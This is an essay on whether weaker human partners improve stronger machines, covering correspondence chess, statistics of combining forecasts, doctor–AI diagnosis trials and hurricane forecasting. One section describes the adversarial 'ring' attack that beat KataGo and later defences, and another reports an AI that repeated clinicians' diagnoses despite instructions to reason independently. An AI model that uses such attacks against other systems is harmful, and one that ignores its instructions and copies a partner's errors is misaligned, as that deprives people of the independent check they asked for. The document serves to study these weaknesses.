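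In 2017 Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, with a move that seemed to lose a piece. An engine could run for days and still evaluate the move that way. But when Edwards entered the next few moves by hand, up to a bishop sacrifice, the engine rated the position as winning for him. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew where to look. Lobanov often played this opening, and his engine had missed the move too.

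Edwards could tell that the engine was wrong about Lobanov's opening because the same engine confirmed his idea once he entered the right position. He had no such confirmation in his longest game of the final, against Sergey Osipov. The pawns were mostly locked in place, and he planned to force one of Osipov's pawns forward three squares in stages, and then expected to break through on the other side of the board. He ran his engines for five days or more on each move, and they rated a dozen or more moves as equally good. He needed about 40 moves to force the pawn forward one square. He believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. He changed his plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

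Edwards still thinks he had a real advantage and that the engines could not assess his plan. But they had rated the moves as equal, and a draw is the expected result if they were right. The plan may have set Osipov problems that a weaker partnership would have failed to solve, or it may have neither helped nor hurt Edwards over the two years of play.

### How the title was decided

Edwards finished with two wins and 14 draws, and neither win came from a plan like the one against Osipov. One losing opponent made a clerical error when entering a move. The other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

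Three other players also scored nine points. The tie-break adds up the final scores of the opponents a player beat, plus half the final scores of those with whom the player drew. All four leaders had beaten the man who forfeited, and each had one other win. Edwards owed his to the clerical error, made by an opponent who finished with 8 points, while the other three leaders beat players who finished with 7.5. That half point put Edwards ahead on the tie-break by 68.25 to 68. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, concludes that technical issues decided the title more than pure skill.

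The forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics* reports 119 draws in the 136 games of the final. The man who forfeited lost 13 of the other 17 games. Only four of the 120 games without him had a winner, including the one with the clerical error, and The Spectator counts one ordinary win.

So most of the human influence visible in the results was harmful. Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that when a machine is much stronger than its human partner, the human has few chances to improve its moves but can still spoil them. They add that the human contribution may move elsewhere instead of disappearing, and cite Krakowski and colleagues' study of chess tournaments. In that study, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once players had strong engines, while skill at choosing and configuring the engines began to matter.

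Edwards advises ambitious players to learn computing, buy a powerful server or two and retire from their jobs. He also blames the poor result of Russian players in a recent team championship mainly on sanctions that kept them from getting fast computers. If he is right, some of the difference in correspondence players' results comes from their equipment rather than their judgment.

### Nearly every game is a draw

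Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in 1968 with 14 points out of 16, three points ahead of the runner-up. Ten players shared the 33rd title in 2025. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of games in many tournaments are now draws. The 34th final began in December 2024, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54 percent of its games had finished by late August 2026, all of them draws. The remaining games may include a few wins, since a player who sees no winning chances has little reason to play on.

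Edwards says that human play could overcome the available engines until around 2021, when neural networks changed how engines evaluated positions. He has since checked his old games with the newer engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. By his account, the human edge lasted a few years longer in correspondence chess than in freestyle chess, where a participant called it negligible in 2017. This fits the idea that more thinking time helps the human, but the evidence is largely one champion's memory of his own games.

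Draws have also become more common in over-the-board games, where players may not use engines. Stockfish 12, a free engine about 130 rating points stronger than its predecessor, came out in September 2020. In 36 of the 38 months from that October, the share of draws was higher than in any month before the pandemic, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). The study had no data on who had used the engine to prepare, so other changes during the pandemic may explain the rise.

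Players still enter despite the draws. Tani reports that 221 people entered the first stage of the 2026 world championship cycle, 23 percent more than the year before. A proposal for a separate division without engines failed to win a majority in the federation's rules committee, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*. Organisers have instead tried two ways to distinguish between players.

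One is a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. Nickel helped set up a trial of it as a tie-break, which began in November 2025 with 13 players and 78 games. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. In a draw, the player with more material gets 3 points and the opponent 1, or each gets 2 if material is level. A reader of Nickel's article objected that the side with less material sometimes has the better position, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar expects White to avoid lifeless openings, because a draw with level material would count as a success for Black.

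The system would certainly separate the players, but by changing their goal. Engines try to win or avoid losing, so for a while a human might help by steering them towards draws in which they have an extra pawn. Programmers could then build engines that aim for the new score. The rule would also penalise a player who gave up a pawn to reach a safe draw, which is good play under the normal rules.

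The other trial keeps the normal scoring but starts each game from an opening that favours one side. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* lists seven players who each meet every opponent twice. The openings come from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between engines. In TCEC, each pair of engines plays an opening from both sides, so that neither gains from the imbalance. Harvey Williamson, who is playing in the correspondence trial, joked in Uski's (2025) forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* that 99 percent of the trial's games would not be draws.

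### What a draw can hide

A player can win only if the opponent, who also has an engine, makes a mistake. A human might therefore suggest better moves than the engine's in every game and still finish with the same score as someone who copied the engine.

The human might also be preventing losses. Edwards calls it a "fantasy" that anyone could draw with the top players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and he challenges people to prove they can. The 98 percent figure can't show whether he is right, because it comes from games in which both sides have a human. Even if engines playing alone lost one game in 20 to these human-engine teams, the teams would still draw nearly all their games with one another. Games from unbalanced openings wouldn't test his claim either, as long as both sides have a human.

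A proper test would use the same engine and hardware with and without a human. The player could overrule the engine in half the games, and in the other half someone would submit the engine's first choice after a fixed thinking time. Both halves would use the same openings with the same colours, and the opponents would not know which kind of game they were playing.

Suppose the engine alone draws 95 percent of its games and loses 5 percent, while the engine with a human draws 98 percent, wins 1 percent and loses 1 percent. Their scores would be:

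engine alone: 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

engine with a human: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.50

This difference would reach two standard errors after about 110 games of each kind, or 220 in all. That is more than the 136 games of the 32nd final, but correspondence players play many games at once, so with enough players the test might take no longer than a championship. If the engine alone also drew 98 percent of its games and lost no more than it won, the human's decisions during the game would make no difference to the results.

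Such a test would not measure the human's work before the game, when someone still has to choose the engine, buy the hardware and prepare the openings. A second test could compare Edwards's set-up with one configured by a program, and might find that the human contributed more at that stage. The organisers could also save each position in which a human overruled the engine, then have engines play it out many times from both the human's move and the engine's. This would show whether the human knew when to step in, but the results would be only as reliable as the engines' play in those positions.

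### Mistakes that nobody at the board notices

Draws can also hide errors that both sides' engines make. Lobanov's opening was safe as long as nobody analysed beyond the point where White seemed to lose a piece. If both players had followed their engines, the game might well have ended in a draw, which would have looked like evidence that the engines were right.

Engines have often misjudged fortresses, positions in which the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can never break through, however much material it has. The endgame that Edwards avoided in his older win is an example. An engine that counts the extra pawn may keep showing an advantage, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for as many moves as the engine searches without losing anything. A person can sometimes see that no plan will work. Tablebases now show whether the stronger side can win when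 seven or fewer pieces remain, but not when there are more.

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. He had no computer help during the games, but he used a method that another program had discovered. He and other researchers had trained that program purely to beat KataGo. The player lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring while playing elsewhere on the board. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

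KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions of this kind, which protects it against the original attack. In 2024, members of the same research group tested that version and two other defences, including a program with a different kind of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence, and the attackers won more than three quarters of their games. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring.

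KataGo had played millions of games against itself without exposing the weakness, because nothing led it to play so strangely. Its strength therefore did not guarantee that it would be right in an unfamiliar position. Human experts had not found the flaw by watching it play, but even an amateur who knew about the ring could tell when the program was wrong.

The researchers could search for that flaw because every game of Go has a winner, which showed which of the attacking program's attempts had worked. A similar search could find questions that an AI forecaster gets badly wrong, using events whose outcomes are known. It would not work for finding flaws in how an AI frames a decision about halting AI training, because no score would show whether an attack had succeeded. If several advisers consult the same few models and agree on the framing, they may agree only because the models share a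 flaw, just as two correspondence players may draw because their engines both missed the same move.

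## When a weaker partner still improves a stronger one

A weaker adviser can sometimes improve a stronger one's advice if the two make different mistakes. Whether this happens depends on how far apart they are in skill and how much their mistakes overlap, since comparing answers doesn't help advisers who always make the same mistakes.

### Averaging two estimates

The simplest case is a forecast of a single number, such as how many months the best Chinese AI model will trail the best American one after a halt. Suppose an AI and a human analyst each estimate this number, and both are unbiased, so their estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. Let s1 be the standard deviation of the stronger partner's errors, which measures their typical size, and let s2 be the same for the weaker partner. Let r be the correlation between the two partners' errors, which is 1 if the errors rise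 and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The team puts a weight w on the weaker partner's estimate and 1 − w on the stronger partner's. The variance of its error, which is the square of the typical error size, is:

(1 − w)² × s1² + w² × s2² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × s1 × s2

If w is 0, this is just s1², the variance of the stronger partner alone. If w is very small, the terms in w² hardly matter, and the variance is about:

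s1² − 2 × w × (s1² − r × s1 × s2)

This is below s1² only if s1² is larger than r × s1 × s2. Dividing both sides by s1 × s2 gives the condition for a useful weaker partner:

r < s1 / s2

If a tiny weight on the weaker partner does not help, no larger weight will, because the variance only rises from there. When r is exactly s1 / s2, the weaker partner's errors behave like the stronger partner's errors with extra noise on top, so the second estimate adds no information. When r is lower, the best weight is:

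w = (s1² − r × s1 × s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2)

The table shows three cases in which s1 is 1 and r is 0.3. The stronger partner alone has a variance of 1 in each.

| Size of weaker partner's errors (s2) | It helps if r is below | Best weight on it | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.55 |
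| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4.85 |

When the partners' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging with an equally good partner cuts the error variance by 35 percent. A partner whose errors are twice as large can still cut it by 4 percent if given a weight of about 0.11, but giving that partner equal weight raises it by 55 percent. Equal weights beat the stronger partner alone only if the weaker partner's errors are less than about 1.46 times as large. The equal weights that worked well in Dawes's studies are therefore risky when one partner is much better than the other.

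The table also shows how the weights change when the AI improves and the analyst does not. An analyst who starts as the AI's equal should get half the weight. That share falls to 11 percent once the AI's errors have halved, and to zero once they have halved again. The analyst would keep some weight for longer if their errors were more independent of the AI's. If r were 0, even a partner with errors four times as large as the AI's should get about 6 percent of the weight and would cut the variance by about the same percentage.

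Averaging does not remove a bias that both partners share. If the AI and the analyst both overestimate the gap by two months because they rely on the same company's announcements, their average will also be two months too high.

The calculation also assumes that both partners are estimating the same thing, which they mostly would not be under the proposal to split strategic advice. If an AI estimates how far a halt would lower the risk of an accident and a minister judges how much avoiding the accident is worth, their answers can't be averaged, and it doesn't matter that the minister is a poor forecaster. A partner who is weaker overall can still be useful if they are better at one component or are the only one entitled to do it. But neither partner's work then offsets the other's errors, which may compound from one component to the next.

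### Choosing between two answers

A team cannot average some kinds of answers, such as medical diagnoses or chess moves. It has to choose one partner's answer each time, so a weaker partner helps only if somebody can recognise enough of the cases in which the weaker partner is right and the stronger one is wrong.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much it helps when an AI's stated confidence shows which of its answers to trust. They had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was the most common. Each person then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Afterwards they saw the correct answer, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was.

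On their own, the participants were right 55 percent of the time. Four of the AIs were right 66 percent of the time and differed only in their confidence. People reached 67 percent with an AI whose confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and 78 percent with one whose confidence almost perfectly separated the two. They also reached 78 percent with a fifth AI, which was right only 55 percent of the time but whose confidence was just as informative.

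The people with the fifth AI had scored 57 percent before its advice. If they could always tell when the AI was right, followed it in those cases and were as accurate as usual in the others, they would score:

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57 ≈ 0.81

Two partners who are each right little more than half the time can together be right about four times in five, but only if the person knows something. According to Li and Steyvers, a person who is guessing should always follow the AI, regardless of the AI's confidence.

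### A weaker chess engine beside a stronger one

Inspired by the freestyle tournaments, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built a centaur entirely out of software so that they could test it over thousands of games. An engine called Maia took the place of the human. Maia learned chess by imitating human games and plays like a strong amateur. Its partner, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. Both engines chose their moves without searching ahead, which chess engines normally do.

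The team played against a version of Stockfish. Whenever Maia and Leela agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their two moves. The researchers compared three kinds of manager:

- The expert was a separate, strong version of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and picked the one it preferred.
- The trained manager saw the position but not the two moves. It had learned from the results of earlier games whether Maia or Leela tended to do better in positions of that kind.
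- The oracle played out a continuation of the game after each move, using the opponent's actual program to produce the replies, and picked the move that led to the better result.

In the first experiment, Maia was slightly stronger than Leela. Each team played 1,000 games from 500 opening positions, with the usual scoring.

| Who played | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
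| Both, with the expert at its lowest search depth | 0.48 |
| Both, with the expert at its most successful search depth | 0.50 |
| Both, with the trained manager | 0.54 |
| Both, with the oracle | 0.80 |

Every manager in the table achieved synergy, but choosing at random between the two moves did not. Making the expert much stronger hardly helped the team, even though at its greatest search depth the expert would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves. The researchers suspect that it picked moves that would work if an expert played the rest of the game, but Maia or Leela had to play it. A consultant can make the same mistake by recommending a strategy that the client lacks the staff to carry out.

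The trained manager did better because it had learned how these particular partners performed. The researchers found that its neural network paid more attention to pieces under attack, so it had learned some chess. They found no sign that it was predicting Maia's or Leela's moves, and they could not reduce what it had learned to a simple rule. A simpler manager, trained to add up features such as the number of pieces and available moves, always chose the same partner.

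They then kept Maia as it was and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against opponents about as strong as Leela. The expert and the trained manager both still improved on Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the two stronger ones, much as human partners stopped adding anything measurable in freestyle chess. The oracle still found large gains with those two versions. It rarely chose Maia's moves, which suggests that a few of them were very valuable but hard to identify.

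The oracle's score overstates what a human could contribute, because the oracle had information about how the opponent would reply. With that information, it could have gained something by choosing between almost any two players that sometimes disagreed. The experiment may also understate a human's contribution in other ways, because freestyle players entered moves by hand and compared several engines as well as choosing between finished suggestions. No real person took part, and Maia matches human moves just over half the time.

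### What the pooled experiments found

A team that averages its estimates with the right weights never does worse than its stronger partner, because it can give the weaker one a weight of zero. The same is true of a team that chooses well between two answers. In practice, however, the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of humans and AI usually do worse than the better partner.

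Both reviews report their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 would mean people with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 percent of people without it. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool experiments that measure accuracy, speed or quality, although a gain in speed may matter much less than a gain in accuracy with the same g.

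In their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 results to get the gain of 0.53 over humans alone. Only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone, and the shortfall of 0.35 against the better partner is based on those 171. Because the two figures come from different sets of experiments, subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much better the AI was than the humans.

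The shortfall is probably real. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.52, and the estimate is still 0.20 without the eight experiments whose results were most out of line. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because "the better partner" means whichever did better in that experiment, and when the two are close, that depends partly on luck. A manager who has to pick a partner in advance will sometimes pick the wrong one.

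*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the 2024 review mostly covers simple classifiers that predate modern language models. The update addresses much of this objection, because it covers only generative AI, shares almost no studies with the earlier review and reaches a similar result. It still lags behind the technology because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

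The type of task also mattered in the earlier review. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams beat the better partner by 0.19, although there were only 34 such results and the true figure could be zero. A person who writes a text with AI can keep the good parts of each partner's work, which is impossible when the answer is a single choice. Strategic advice includes both kinds of work, since an adviser creates a list of options and then chooses one.

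Neither review settles whether humans and AI should divide the work. The three earlier experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance had an average synergy of 0.22, with a confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.87. In the update, synergy was higher in experiments that divided the work, with a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 3 percent of the time if dividing the work had no effect. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests. Testing 20 irrelevant features would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average. They call the analysis exploratory and want experiments that vary the division of labour directly.

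### Doctors diagnosing with AI

Diagnosis is a good field for such comparisons, because researchers can score a doctor, an AI and the two together on the same patients. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The doctors had to name three possible diagnoses, list the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely and propose further tests.

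Doctors had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. On these figures, giving doctors access to GPT-4 closed only about a ninth of the gap. The result for GPT-4 alone is less certain than the others because it comes from three runs through the six cases, using instructions the researchers had refined beforehand. They estimated its lead over doctors without AI at 16 points, with a range of 2 to 30. They suggest that training doctors to write better instructions might help.

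Later studies found much larger gains when doctors or medical students used a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85 percent and zero. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then did so again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent for doctors of intermediate rank and from 59 to 83 percent for senior ones. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

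These gains are augmentation. Two trials from 2026 help answer the separate question of whether the doctors added anything to the AI.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step format helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over radiologists working alone. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

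The radiologists were fairly good at telling when the step-by-step advice was wrong. They accepted it more than 90 percent of the time when its diagnosis was right and only 30 percent of the time when it was wrong. With the list of five, they accepted a wrong first suggestion between 63 and 80 percent of the time. The researchers think a list can look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else.

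Rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps only if the radiologist then finds the right one, and a rough calculation shows that the radiologists often did not. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases. The radiologists rejected up to 9 percent of its right answers, which lost them up to 7 points. They also rejected 70 percent of its wrong answers, which made up 14 percent of all cases. If they had replaced all of those with the right diagnosis, they would have beaten GPT-4 by at least about 7 points. Since they did not beat it, they found the right diagnosis in at most about half of those cases.

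The advantage of the step-by-step format may be smaller than it looks, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason in steps. The researchers found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format when they compared only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format.

### Adding to the AI's answer instead of filtering it

Treatment plans allow a third way of combining answers, because a plan contains many separate actions and one partner can add those the other has forgotten. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions. The score rewards a plan for including appropriate actions and penalises it for harmful ones, with more weight where a mistake could do serious harm. The main problem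 for most AI systems was leaving things out, and omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

In a randomized study in April 2026, 101 general doctors each wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. AI improved their scores, but they still scored below leading AI models working alone. Those who used AI averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case, and they often left out good recommendations it had made.

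Wu and colleagues then calculated how the doctors would have scored if they had added every one of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's answers. The doctors, though the weaker partner, had thought of useful actions that the AI had missed, but they lost more than they gained by filtering its suggestions.

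A weaker partner's suggestions can improve a stronger one's plan by including things the stronger partner missed. In an invented example, a patient needs ten actions, of which the AI lists eight and the doctor six. If their omissions are unrelated, the doctor will list on average 60 percent of the two actions the AI missed, so the combined plan will cover about 9.2 of the ten. If the doctor's six are all among the AI's eight, the combined plan will cover only eight.

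This is the best evidence in these trials that a weaker human partner can help a stronger AI, but it is a calculation about combined plans that no doctor submitted. It also compares those plans with what GPT-5.4 produced in short conversations with busy doctors. GPT-5.4 might have filled the same gaps by itself if asked more carefully.

A minister's staff advising on a halt in AI training could use the same method for the list of options. They could write their own list before looking at the AI's and then merge the two, since an extra option takes little time to consider. Merging does not work for the final recommendation, because the government has to choose one.

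### Keeping the partners' errors apart

The order in which the partners answer can affect how much their errors overlap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which a clinician and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent with traditional resources. The three-point gap between the two orders may well be due to chance.

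The order made a much clearer difference to the AI. When it answered second, it repeated all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, even though it was instructed to reason independently, compared with 3 percent when it answered first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. Some agreement is harmless, because two partners who are both right will agree, but an AI that copies the clinician's list also copies its mistakes. In the averaging example, a partner with errors twice as large should get some weight when r, the correlation between the partners' errors, is 0.3, and none when it is 0.6.

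People also copy machines. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors with PULSE, an AI system that searches the medical literature. The doctors were less accurate on rarer diseases, while PULSE was not. Working with PULSE helped the doctors correct their initial errors but also risked automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. To keep their errors independent, the doctor and the AI would each have to commit to an answer before seeing the other's.

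An AI can also improve another AI's work if the two make different errors. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review one another's treatment plans. Teams of models from different companies outperformed models that reviewed their own work by an average of 2.6 percentage points, probably because their models make partly different mistakes. Adding models did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review. Still, to improve an AI's answer, a human now has to add something that a second AI would not.

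Working with AI may also make the human partner weaker. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. Critics point out that the patients before and after were not alike and that the study followed only 19 doctors, so it is weak evidence that their skill declined. If such a decline is real, s2 will rise while better machines lower s1, and doctors' opinions will be worth adding only if their errors become increasingly independent of the machine's.

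## Hurricane and rainfall forecasting: people correcting models

The trials with doctors each tested one or two versions of an AI over a short period. Weather forecasters have adjusted computer predictions for decades, and government agencies score both the original and the adjusted predictions. The agencies' records show what people added as the computer predictions improved.

### How forecasters make and score an official forecast

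The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm or hurricane in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast predicts the path of the storm's centre (the track) and the strength of its winds (the intensity) up to five days ahead.

Forecasters have about three hours to prepare each forecast. The main physics models, which calculate how the atmosphere will move, take longer than that to run, so forecasters use the previous run and shift it to match the storm's current position. They also see simple averages, which weight several models equally, and corrected averages, which give more weight to models that have done well and adjust for their usual biases. The forecaster then decides how far to follow each one. Because nobody forecasts without the models, the records can show whether people improve on them but not how well people would forecast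 alone.

After the season, the center compares each forecast with the "best track", its reconstruction of what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

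The baseline is a statistical model that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and patterns in past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, official three-day track forecasts missed by an average of 85.2 nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.15 miles) and the baseline by 293.6, so the official forecasts' skill was 71 percent.

The center draws the best track itself and smooths out short wobbles, so the track can be five or ten miles from the storm's exact position. That matters little when the forecast errors are much larger, and the models are scored against the same best track on the same occasions.

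### Twenty years against the models

Averages of models had historically beaten the official track forecast, although the official forecast won at some ranges in 2005 (Franklin 2006, *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). A simple average beat the official forecast at a few ranges in 2014 (Cangialosi and Franklin 2015, *2014 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*), and the averages were slightly ahead again in 2016 (Cangialosi and Franklin 2017, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2016 Hurricane Season*).

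The table below adds average Atlantic track errors, in nautical miles, from *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2015 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2016) and *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025). The last error column shows the error of whichever physics model turned out best at that range.

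| Season | Days ahead | Forecasts compared | Official | Simple average | Best physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3 | 183 | 146.1 | 148.0 | 163.3 |
| 2005 | 5 | 71 | 248.4 | 249.9 | 263.1 |
| 2015 | 3 | 70 | 114.7 | 115.1 | 81.9 |
| 2015 | 5 | 36 | 220.2 | 256.8 | 142.9 |
| 2024 | 3 | 150 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 76.3 |
| 2024 | 5 | 79 | 115.3 | 140.2 | 152.8 |
| 2025 | 3 | 103 | 81.4 | 98.8 | 100.4 |
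| 2025 | 5 | 59 | 168.5 | 189.7 | 174.5 |

Between 2005 and 2024, the errors of the official three-day forecast and the simple average both fell by more than half. The forecasters' lead over the average at that range was less than 2 percent in 2005, 2015 and 2024. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better models and better observations to feed them. Forecasters had a larger lead at five days in 2015 and 2024, but over 2022–24 as a whole, the official forecasts and the simple average had about the same skill.

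Results from a single season can be misleading, because one storm produces many forecasts that can go wrong together. In 2015 the forecasters and most models failed to predict that Hurricane Joaquin would move southwest over the Bahamas, but the European physics model predicted it correctly. Joaquin accounted for 28 of that season's 96 official three-day forecasts. Without it, the average error of those official forecasts would have been about 81 nautical miles instead of 125. The forecasters had the European model's prediction but did not give it enough weight.

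Giving more weight to models with good records does not always help either. A corrected average from Florida State University was the best of the averages in 2004, but in 2005 it was less accurate than a simple average for forecasts three to five days ahead. Franklin suggests that two models that had been strong at those ranges became weak, which would have made the old weights misleading, a risk that Dawes's equal weights avoid.

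The results for intensity forecasts are similarly close. The official three-day error in the Atlantic was 19.3 knots in 2005, 13.9 in 2015 and 13.3 in 2024, while the error of a simple average was 19.5, 13.5 and 12.6.

Rainfall forecasters had much the same experience. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (David Novak and colleagues, 2014) examined about two decades of forecasts from another US government center. For rainfall of at least an inch in the next day, the center's forecasters did 20 to 40 percent better than two American models and 5 to 15 percent better than the European one. But they did not beat the best averages of many model runs once a program had corrected those averages for bias and added local detail. Forecasters generally improved temperature forecasts most when they changed the computer's figure by 8°F or more, which suggests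 they could recognise some of its large mistakes.

### AI models in 2025 and 2026

The center first used AI models in its daily work during the 2025 season. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's training data included nearly 5,000 historical storms from an expert-curated database. Forecasters' past work reconstructing storms thus helped train a model that now often outperforms them.

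The next table compares the model's average error in 2025 with the official forecast's. The percentages are calculated from the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues list, and exclude the first few storms, when the model was not yet available.

| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% lower | 1% higher | 1% higher | 9% higher |
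| 2 | 16% lower | 6% lower | 6% lower | 12% higher |
| 3 | 18% lower | 14% lower | equal | 23% higher |
| 4 | 2% lower | 27% lower | 1% higher | 10% higher |
| 5 | 3% higher | 22% lower | 7% higher | 18% higher |

The AI was clearly better than the forecasters at predicting storm tracks, except at the longest ranges in the Atlantic and the shortest in the Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as theirs in the Atlantic and less accurate in the Pacific. Its three-day track forecasts in the Atlantic were about as accurate as official 63-hour forecasts, a gain of roughly nine hours. Google DeepMind claims a gain of more than a day, but that figure comes from comparing its model with other models on storms from 2023 and 2024.

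The European model had an even larger lead over the official forecast in 2015, but it did not last. The evidence for DeepMind's lead is stronger, because that lead appeared in two oceans and continued into a second season. By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model was ahead of the official track forecast by up to 30 percent at five days across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On intensity, it was still only about level with the official forecast, and a corrected average was doing best.

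Forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions while they wrote their own. Their three-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 beat the simple average of physics models by 18 percent, far more than in the earlier seasons in the table. That average did not include DeepMind, so forecasters most likely moved their forecasts part of the way towards the AI's. This would be augmentation without synergy, since copying the AI would have given an even smaller error. People whose errors differed enough from the AI's could have improved on it, but at most lead times these forecasters did not.

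A fairer comparison for the forecasters would now be an average that includes the AI. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes corrected averages as the guidance forecasters rely on most, and DeepMind also beat those averages in 2025. If an average of DeepMind and the physics models did better than DeepMind alone, forecasters would have to beat that average to show that they improved the track forecast.

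### Recognising when the models are wrong

The best measured evidence for human judgment concerns rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The center scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A hypothetical forecaster who correctly predicts six episodes, misses six and raises three false alarms scores 6/15, or 0.4. Correctly predicting that nothing will happen earns no credit, because that is easy on most days. In both oceans in 2023–25, the official forecasts scored higher on this index than the models in the comparison and correctly predicted a larger share of the episodes. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model entered service, so the result may not hold for AI models.

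The official forecasts still tended to underestimate these storms. In the Atlantic, they were 16 knots too low on average in 2020–24, compared with 26 knots in 2010–14.

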